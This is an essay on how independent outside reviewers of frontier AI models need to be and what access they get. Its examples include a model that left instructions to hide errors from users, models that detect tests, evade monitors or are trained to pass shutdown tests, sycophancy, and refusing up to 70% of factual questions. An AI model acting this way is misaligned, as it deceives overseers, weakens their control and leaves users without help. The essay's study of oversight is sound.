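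Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven programmers, working alone, each wrote a version from the same requirements, and the researchers ran a million tests on every version. Several versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have by chance, because the programmers had made mistakes in the same places. The researchers rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

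The engineer Jack Ganssle, who quotes the conclusion, stresses that it came with many caveats. The experiment covered a single programming problem, and shared errors do more harm to voting than to review. If two versions out of three fail together, they outvote the correct one, whereas a flaw in an AI system gets past three reviewers only if all three miss it. The experiment shows that we can't multiply reviewers' failure rates together just because they worked separately, but it doesn't show that extra reviewers are useless.

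Teams can also have the opposite problem and disagree about the same material. For *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (2018), Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues gave 29 teams, with 61 analysts in total, the same data on 2,053 footballers in four European leagues. They asked every team whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. The teams' odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 1.31 means that the odds of a red card were 31% higher for darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams used 21 different combinations of background factors, such as a player's position.

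A client who hired only one of these teams would have received a single confident answer, with no sign of how much it depended on the team's choices. That is a good reason to hire several, but we can't tell from the disagreement which teams were wrong, or whether any of them made an error. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021), in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?*, reanalysed the data and attributed the disagreement to the question, which the teams had interpreted differently. They found that the results fell within a narrow range once the question was precise.

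"Is this model safe to release?" is a vaguer question than the one about red cards. If three teams give three different answers, they may have had different users in mind, or different ideas of acceptable risk. The disagreement is much more useful if the teams write down beforehand exactly what they are estimating, because they can then trace their differences to a particular assumption. They could agree on the question and still choose their own methods.

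### The two weapons laboratories

The United States has relied on something close to a permanent two-team arrangement for its nuclear weapons. Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore each design the explosive core of American warheads. After the country stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992, both laboratories came to rely on computer simulations and each other's criticism to check their weapons.

According to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), the two laboratories use different computer codes and physical models, including different accounts of how plutonium behaves under pressure. When their teams start from different assumptions and reach similar results, both laboratories trust the results more. When the results differ, the teams look for the reason. Since 2008, each laboratory's director has also been able to request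 an assessment of its weapons by a team at the other laboratory. That team uses its own models and reports directly to the director who requested the assessment.

The U.S. Code's *Annual assessments and reports to the President and Congress* requires the head of each nuclear weapons laboratory to have a "red team" that challenges the laboratory's yearly assessment. The team must include experts from the other two weapons laboratories. One of the three, Sandia, engineers the non-nuclear parts. The law also allows for separate teams that receive all the test data and do their own calculations and experiments. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) reports that in its latest yearly assessment, the thirtieth, it and Los Alamos formally reviewed each other's weapons.

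The laboratories gave the National Academies several examples of reviewers' contributions. Sandia's own reviewers had missed a mathematical error in a safety signal, which was found by a visitor from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had not worked on weapons systems. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how plutonium ages until someone with a background in nuclear fuel but not weapons suggested a method that both then adopted. In both cases, the person who helped came from outside the usual group of reviewers. However, the laboratories picked these examples themselves, and without test explosions, nobody can count the errors that both Los Alamos and Livermore have missed.

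All this takes a lot of effort. Each laboratory takes part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them internal. In 1996 and 1997 two teams separately re-examined the whole W76 warhead, but the laboratories then switched to smaller reviews, which they found less cumbersome. Mello (2014), a critic of the laboratories, accepts the need for peer review but thinks it doesn't justify so much duplication of staff and equipment.

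How the reviews were run also mattered. In a later competition to design a replacement warhead, each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting that included the officials who would choose between them. Both designs improved, but the process left deep resentment. In the reviews that go privately to a director, by contrast, no funding decision depends on the result and neither side wins or loses. The closest equivalent in AI would be for rival developers to examine each other's models, an option that ranked near the bottom of the GovAI survey. Two companies competing for the same customers would be in the same position as the rival warhead designers, with even more at stake.

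Teams can also become less independent over time. The National Academies report a concern that Los Alamos and Livermore are becoming too similar, because staff move between them and the government encourages them to share codes and methods. Sharing saves money and helps people understand each other's work, but the committee recommended that both laboratories keep separate design capabilities and continue to use different approaches.

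### How extra reviewers can backfire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: common causes of failure, shirking and overcompensation.

Sagan illustrated common causes with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan assumed that 40% of engine failures are of this destructive kind. If each engine also failed on 1% of flights and the plane could fly on one, a plane with one engine would crash on 1% of flights, one with two on about 0.8%, and one with three on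 about 1.2%. Real engines fail far less often, but the 1% rate makes the sums easy. In this example, a plane with two engines is safer than a plane with one, but a plane with three is more dangerous than either.

A reviewer can damage the work of others in a similar way. If one team's test questions leak into a model's training data, they are no longer a valid test for any team that uses them. More commonly, perhaps, a respected team finds nothing and the others then look less carefully. This leads to Sagan's second objection, shirking, which is that people make less effort when they know somebody else is checking too. His example in The American Scholar's *On the Brink* is an August 2007 flight in which a bomber carried six nuclear-armed missiles across the United States while its pilots believed the missiles were conventional. Several people could have checked them, but each assumed somebody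 else would.

Don Norman, a psychologist and design researcher, gives another example in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches had been installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. Norman suspects that having so many reviewers was part of the problem. He may be right, but diligent reviewers could also have missed the error if they had all worked from the same faulty drawing.

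In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. By the formula given earlier, two guards together are 84% effective, three about 83%, and five only 56%. With six guards, nobody makes any effort. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that the result depends heavily on the choice of model. If each new guard instead reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, combined effectiveness rises to about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is only 5%, it climbs to nearly 100%. Bunn also noted that no public data showed which of these curves was right.

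Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three objections, including the one about common causes. But a simulation built from Sagan's hypotheses can only show that they are consistent with each other, not how strong the effects are at a real site.

Making each team responsible for a particular area discourages shirking, because no team can assume that another will do the work, but it also removes the overlap that was the reason for having several teams. If one team covers biology, another cybersecurity and the third internal monitoring, only one team looks for each flaw. This may still be worthwhile, because each team has more time and knows its subject better, but the calculations for repeated checking no longer apply. It might be better to have the teams cover the same ground and sign separate reports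 before they see each other's, so that everyone can see what each team missed.

Sagan's third objection, overcompensation, is that people take greater risks because they feel protected. He cites the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 as an example. The joint that failed had two rubber seals, called O-rings, the second a backup for the first. On the night before the launch, managers at the company that made the rocket boosters at first wanted to wait for warmer weather, but they changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal. Other scholars attribute the decision to pressure to launch, or to an engineering culture that had gradually come to treat warning signs as normal, and we can't test which explanation is right. But the managers did treat the seals as independent, even though the same cold had stiffened both and could disable both.

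An AI developer could make the same mistake by cutting its own testing because three outside teams will also test the model, or by launching a riskier model because three teams have approved it. If the teams share a blind spot, the developer has taken on more risk without the protection it expected.

### What would make AI reviewers independent of one another?

Reviewers can be independent of the developer without being independent of each other. Three charities that refuse all money from AI companies could still make the same mistakes if they hired from the same university departments and ran the same tests. Conversely, Los Alamos and Livermore are both funded by the US government but have kept different codes and models.

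The most useful way for the teams to differ is probably in their methods. If three teams rerun Kestrel's research test with the company's own script, they will all get 47. A team that writes its own tasks doesn't depend on that script, and a team that reads the logs of what Kestrel did may notice that some supposed failures look like successes. The teams could also use different kinds of evidence. One might test the finished model, another might examine how its behaviour changed during training, and a third might interview the engineers who use it.

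Training matters because it affects what people think of looking for. A biologist and a computer security expert will worry about different failures, and it took a physicist and a philosopher together to find the gap in the collider argument. A team from another field may be worse at the job overall, but it can still add more than another good team would. Suppose two good teams share the 30% blind spot and together find 64% of flaws. A third good team with the same blind spot would raise this to 68%, and no number of such teams could get past 70%. A weak team that finds only 20% of flaws, but is equally likely to find any flaw, including those in the blind spot, would raise the total to 71%. The weak team adds nothing if it finds only the easy flaws that the others have already found.

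Differences in funding also help, because teams that all hope for the developer's next contract may each soften a doubtful finding. Even a dozen such teams would then all err towards calling the system safe. Adding a reviewer whose income comes from elsewhere makes this less likely but may introduce the opposite bias. Ord and colleagues point out that an opponent of a technology may want to find danger as much as its advocate wants to find safety. Including both on the panel makes sense if each has to show evidence that the other can check.

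Shared tools are easier to overlook. AI reviewers often use the same software to run tests and the same public sets of questions, so one bug or one badly written question can mislead them all. Common standards carry a similar risk, because if every team must follow one testing procedure, they will all miss whatever it leaves out. The Frontier Model Forum still has a good reason to want common standards, since Silberzahn's teams were so hard to compare. A reasonable compromise would be to require some standard tests and reserve part of each team's time for tests of its own choosing.

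AI assistants make this problem more serious. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog, notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have begun to experiment again with writing many versions of the same program. Review could become cheaper in the same way, and a team might have fifty AI reviewers read the logs overnight. But if the reviewers are copies of one model, they have all had identical training, unlike any group of human reviewers. Their errors would probably be at least as alike as those of Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers, though an experiment on people can't show how alike they would be.

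Human teams that depend on the same AI assistant would have the same problem. Suppose three teams all use it to choose which of a million log entries a person should read, and it selects the relevant entry for 80% of flaws. Together, the teams can't find more than 80% of flaws this way, however skilled their staff. If the assistant comes from the developer under review, so does the teams' blind spot. Teams could avoid some of this by using models from different companies and having people read a random sample of the entries the assistant didn't select.

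If a model detects when it is being tested, as GPT-6.2 Astra sometimes seems to, every team that relies on recognisable tests may miss the same problems. A fourth team might then be more useful observing how the model behaves in ordinary use.

The people who review frontier AI also form a small circle. Some of them, like Brundage, know what to look for because they have worked inside or alongside the developers. But they have also read the same papers and absorbed many of the same ideas about which dangers matter. Staff who move between Los Alamos and Livermore raise the same worry, but AI review is a much younger profession and has had less time to develop separate traditions.

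Bunn suggested settling the argument about guards with data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already stage. A developer or government could similarly measure how independent a set of reviewers is by planting known flaws in a test model, having each team examine it separately, and comparing the flaws they find. If every team missed the same flaws, another team of the same kind would be a poor use of money. The exercise would not measure how well the teams find flaws that nobody had thought to plant.

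## What access do reviewers need, and what have they been given?

Reviewers with different training, funding and methods will still share a blind spot if the developer shows them all the same small part of the evidence. Ten teams that can only type questions into a finished model will all miss a fault that appears only in the training records. Casper, Ezell and colleagues made an early case for wider access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Auditors with black-box access see only a model's inputs and outputs. The paper argues that rigorous auditors also need to examine the model's inner workings, as well as data, code and documents outside the model.

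The access reviewers need depends on the claim they are checking. Suppose Kestrel's developer claims that Kestrel never tries to evade the software monitoring its work. A reviewer with little access to the company's systems and records could learn less about that claim in a month than a reviewer with more access could learn in a week.

### What each level of access can test

At the lowest level, reviewers send requests to the finished model and read the answers, as any customer can. They may not need the developer's cooperation. METR's *Featured Research* lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that involved no contact with either company. With this access, a reviewer can test the claim that the public model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, since one successful attack disproves it. The reviewer can't test the claim that the model lacks this knowledge,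 because it can give the same refusal whether or not it has the knowledge.

Queries are also a poor way to find rare behaviour. Suppose a reviewer gives Kestrel 1,000 tasks and it never tries to evade monitoring. If it tries in a fraction r of tasks, the chance of seeing no attempts is (1 − r)^1000, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.3%. So the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. But if the company's engineers run Kestrel 100,000 times a day, a rate just below that would still mean almost 300 attempts a day. Even this weak limit assumes that the test tasks resemble real work, and they may not. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, says it is very hard to make results informative outside the settings of the test.

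Developers have often let outsiders query their systems before release. OpenAI has shared early versions with outside testers since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. In July 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI reports in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that early access helped the centre's team understand the system's architecture before attacking the released version. Early access gives developers more time to fix faults, but it doesn't change which claims a reviewer can test.

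The next level of access adds the model's raw reasoning and versions of the model without safeguards. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and customers usually see a summary at most. A version without safeguards lacks some of the filters or training that make the public model refuse some requests. The UK's AI Security Institute had both when it tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse in 2025, according to TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI*. For its Frontier Risk Report, METR got the raw reasoning of the most capable internal models at all four developers.

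A reviewer at this level can test whether Kestrel could help to make a nerve agent if somebody got past its filters. The reviewer can also check whether Kestrel's written reasoning identifies a task as a possible test, but can't establish that this reasoning is complete. A model may reach a decision without writing it down, and a developer that penalised suspicious-looking reasoning during training may have taught the model to leave it out.

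Reviewers can study how a model came to behave as it does if they have its weights and training checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. For example, a developer might claim that the model began hiding mistakes late in training and that a fix removed the habit. Reviewers can test this claim by comparing checkpoints. With access to the weights, they can also train the model a little more to see whether the habit returns, or measure its internal computations as it runs, as interpretability researchers do. Reviewers can do all of this on the developer's own machines, without taking a copy of the model away.

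But a model's weights don't show whether a good test score is genuine. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group. He says a model may do well on a shutdown-resistance test because its developer trained it for that test. Only the training data and logs can show whether this happened.

The highest level of access includes those records, along with code, incident reports and conversations with staff. With this access, a reviewer can test whether training rewarded deception, or whether Kestrel has tried to evade its monitor during ordinary work inside the company. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, had begun to leave instructions telling future versions to hide errors from users. Someone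 who tested only the finished model could easily have missed that. But no records can prove what the next version will do, and a log of only what the monitor detected can't prove that it detected everything.

Conversations with staff matter because outsiders don't know which records exist. If nobody tells Kestrel's reviewers that one team runs the model on a separate cluster with no monitoring, they may read every monitoring log in the company and conclude that there are no problems.

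### How much the reviewer takes on trust

A developer can give reviewers many records and still choose which ones they see. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much a reader must assume to believe the conclusion. They propose four grades, called AI Assurance Levels (AALs), and recommend the lowest, AAL-1, as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-2 requires more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and covers risks across the whole company.

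To check the claim about Kestrel's monitoring, an AAL-1 reviewer might read the logs the company provides and report that they contain no attempts at evasion. An AAL-2 reviewer might also ask engineers which uses of Kestrel the logs leave out. An AAL-4 reviewer would have to establish that nobody had deleted anything from the logs. The paper says AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, so for now every outside review of a frontier developer depends partly on the developer's good faith.

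Brundage and colleagues also suggest ways to share sensitive material without letting it leak. A company could show some documents only to a few members of the audit team, on site and under a stricter confidentiality agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material too sensitive to share directly. The second idea looks weaker after the Hugging Face investigation, in which the outside researchers had so many transcripts to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. The researchers could go back to the transcripts, which a reviewer who receives only a summary can't do.

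### What outsiders could see before the September pledges

In early 2026, most reviewers who had access to more than the finished model got it through documents. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examined part of Anthropic's February risk report. METR's evidence included a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR therefore had part of the highest level of access without much of the levels below it. Reviewers can expose a weak argument by asking good questions, but they usually have to trust the developer's answers.

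The investigation of the Hugging Face attack went deeper. OpenAI first offered researchers from METR and Redwood two days on its premises. According to Reuters, this grew to six days over three trips, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. Under the original offer, they would have written their report without those transcripts. They praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave and stood by their findings. They also said that their worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had affected their judgement calls about drafting and redaction.

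From 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI also ran a pilot in which METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They were accompanied on site, and their OpenAI devices stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

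### The September pledges and the talks over publication

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to improve models more slowly. The first step in his plan was to put independent evaluators inside AI companies, according to Clubic, and Anthropic committed to doing this. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would do so too, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

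Neither company defined the phrase precisely enough to settle later arguments, but it still has meaning. Few engineers can read customers' data or the company's legal advice, but employees can usually browse shared documents and ask colleagues questions without first getting permission. The most useful wording is probably one that METR published in October and Mother Jones quotes: access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

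Later in September, Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic had not yet settled what Faculty would see or how it would report. Meanwhile, evaluators published a letter asking for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

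The companies had seemed to accept the second of these conditions. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that in private both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October. One of these people said that Anthropic's position had begun to shift by 8 October.

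The companies feared that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. The fear is reasonable, because a handful of organisations review all the leading developers. The parties discussed having company staff watch the evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. But some of these secrets are also safety evidence. A description of how a company trains its model to reason may be worth billions to a competitor, and a reviewer may need the same description to judge whether the model's written reasoning can be trusted.

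Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not want approval over the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. The summer pilot at OpenAI had not followed this practice, although METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

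### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October, during these talks, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. All three wanted outsiders to see more of the company's safety work, and the dispute over their dismissal is partly about what an employee may tell a reviewer.

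OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a statement that Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces, its research leaders say that the breach went beyond what the three had described in public and had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the company suspected the three of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their Signal messages to disappear.

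The researchers say the reason was a pretext. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he writes that the company told him he had lost his job over how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he adds. Balesni says OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies sharing any of its intellectual property. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), he believes the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

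The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right. We would expect someone hiding a leak to use disappearing messages, but many people use them out of habit. OpenAI may have good legal reasons not to publish details of a personnel case, but those reasons would not explain why the researchers, as they say, never received a written explanation.

Whoever is right, the case affects the highest level of access. An engineer who isn't sure what she may tell a reviewer will probably say less, and has little to gain from finding out where the limit is. In an open letter, which thezvi reprints in part in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

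### METR's team at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. They have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic, Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The METR employees have no access to customers' data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details after an internal review when the stakes justify it.

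METR also had to accept some limits. Its team is bound by confidentiality agreements and works apart from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

Few other evaluators will get these terms soon. CNA describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second tier learn more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR is the only evaluator in it. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

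Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners permanently inside the largest banks, but admits that the parallel isn't perfect. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, thinks the comparison counts against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff. He argues that six people who receive everything an employee can read will spend most of their time keeping up and will have to leave much of it unread.

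That is a fair objection to treating METR's presence as proof that Anthropic is safe, but a weaker one to giving METR broad access, because a team that can look anywhere can choose where to spend its time. A team with a narrow assignment has less to read only because the company has already decided what matters.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess four claims, which thezvi quotes from the announcements: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. If the six work full time, they will put in about 17 times as much time as the two researchers did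 in the three-week summer pilot.

METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. METR can sample checkpoints, model activity records and monitoring records from that run, and it can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse the inner workings of models to help monitor and debug training runs. It will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them, so its work is closer to technical assistance than to review.

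The fourth assessor, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, examines OpenAI's own alignment tests. Its terms are the clearest because Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists them. For six weeks from early December, its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also read selected tests, a large number of transcripts from training and evaluation, and documents in which OpenAI argues that a model is safe. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publicly report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

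The table compares the two companies' programmes. It draws on Transluce's terms and, for the others, on the accounts in CNA, Clubic, thezvi, UA.News, Mother Jones and NPR. A dash marks a point these accounts leave open.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 6 | 6 | – | – | – |
| Duration | – | 4 months | – | 6 weeks; both sides intend about 8 more in early 2027 | – |
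| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about models subverting control | Misbehaviour in one training run; a second assessment under discussion | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Inner workings of models during training |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, privileged material, model architecture | Whatever falls outside the agreed claims, models and dates; some items for technical, security or commercial reasons | Whatever falls outside the chosen run and agreed access | Whatever falls outside the selected models, tests and records, unless OpenAI agrees | – |
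| Contact with employees | Staff encouraged to share as with a colleague | Approved staff; Apollo can suggest others | – | Approved researchers | – |
| Internal messaging | – | No | No | No | No |
| Redaction right | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion | – | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models | – |
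| May reviewers say that redactions affect a finding? | Yes, and they can dispute them publicly | Yes | – | Yes | – |

The biggest difference is in what reviewers can see by default. METR's team at Anthropic can look at whatever an employee in a risk team could, unless it falls into an excluded category. At OpenAI, an assessor needs a reason and an agreement before looking. If a fault lies somewhere that neither side thought of, reviewers could come across it under the first arrangement but probably not under the second.

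Anthropic's exclusions still leave a serious gap. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had warned colleagues about new architectures that might make models more capable but harder to monitor, because less of the models' reasoning would appear in words. If Anthropic adopted such an architecture, METR would need the company's permission to see the part of the system that made the model harder to monitor.

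### Redactions, attestations and internal models

Apollo, Transluce and METR's team at Anthropic are all allowed to say publicly when redactions affect their conclusions. This protects readers even if the reviewers never do so, because when reviewers are free to object to a redaction and don't, we have some reason to think that nothing important is missing. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, the researchers couldn't disclose redactions independently, so readers could infer nothing from their silence. But even with this protection, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, though not merely because the finding is unfavourable. Readers would then have to take the conclusion on Apollo's word.

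Under a separate rule, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team turned off a monitor for a weekend. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can report the shutdown. Otherwise it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't tell readers about the monitor. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing office rumours as findings, but an incident that left no record may also stay private if OpenAI wants it to.

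Transluce faces the strictest limit on publication because it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Many of the year's incidents involved such models. The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board receives the unredacted report, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redaction to it.

### Is this the access that Altman promised?

Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". In a post that thezvi quotes, Balesni writes that outside auditors were already negotiating over small improvements to their access in the week he left OpenAI. He asked colleagues why they were having these conversations at all, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. According to thezvi, all three dismissed researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise.

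Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes the most specific criticisms in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She says the assessors' scopes are very narrow and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx values conversations with employees because they "tell you what you're missing". None of the assessors can read staff messages on Slack.

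Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, objects mainly that METR's assignment is extremely narrow. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, which matter more now that California has sued the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports the state attorney general's claim that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". Apollo will look for some of this behaviour in internal use, but thezvi points out that none of the four firms is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Calvin still thinks the agreements are reasonable if they are a first step.

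In response, OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they hear informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was sharing some of its most sensitive tools and models, the ones that matter most for judging its safety claims.

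No binding standard exists, but OpenAI had several models to work from. The evaluators' letter dates from September, and Transluce plans to document its conditions under AEF-1, a published standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and publish the limits on access. A month before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic showed that a developer could give outsiders most of what its risk teams see. The lack of a binding standard explains why the details vary, but not why OpenAI's offer in November differed from what Altman had promised in September.

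A better defence of the November terms is that narrow access can be enough to test a narrow claim. To examine whether a training run rewarded deception, Apollo needs the data, the rewards and the checkpoints, but not Slack. OpenAI has agreed to provide the relevant data, rewards and checkpoints. Apollo may produce stronger evidence on that claim than six people with free access to a company would. But neither Apollo nor any other assessor has the access needed to find out whether OpenAI picked the right four claims.

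OpenAI's promise to deepen the relationships will be fairly easy to check. Transluce's six weeks end around mid-January 2027, and its report is due to list the requests OpenAI turned down. The longer assessment that the two sides intend for early 2027 would cover more models and show Transluce how test results affect release decisions, which the current pilot does not.

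## What have outside reviews found that developers had missed?

Outsiders had published several reviews of the leading developers before the access agreements of autumn 2026. A review can find a new fact, show that the developer's evidence doesn't support its conclusion, or confirm what the developer said. With Kestrel, for example, reviewers might discover the faulty scoring script. They might accept the score of 47 but object that the test is too narrow to rule out danger, or they might rerun everything and agree. Confirmation has some value, but it doesn't show that the developer missed anything. Even a new fact is only weak evidence that the developer missed something if its own staff would have found it a week later.

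### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Both used the interface open to any outside programmer, with some safety filters turned off, and they exchanged results before publishing them on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests, in which a version of Claude played the user in about 1,250 long conversations and Claude also graded the replies.

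OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models, or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the researchers expected to help with clearly harmful requests, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. Every model except o3, including Anthropic's, was sometimes sycophantic. In the worst cases, a model agreed with a user who seemed to be delusional.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get past their safety training. In tests of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of questions, which avoids mistakes but makes a model less useful.

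OpenAI says Anthropic's findings mostly confirmed what it already knew. It writes that it had found similar results for its reasoning models, and that the weaknesses Anthropic reported generally matched problems it was working on. Nobody outside OpenAI can check what it knew beforehand. OpenAI does credit Anthropic with testing less common situations, such as whether a model would report wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative. Anthropic says it learned about limitations in its own models, but names only broad areas such as robustness.

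The exercise is also hard to connect to any particular change. Both companies say that their next models improved on some of the same weaknesses, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 about a month after the tests ended, which left little time for the results to affect its training. A different review that summer led to a better documented change. OpenAI had retrained gpt-oss, a model whose weights it planned to publish, to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside assessors spent several weeks reviewing this work and their advice led the company to change the final procedure. OpenAI published a list of the recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

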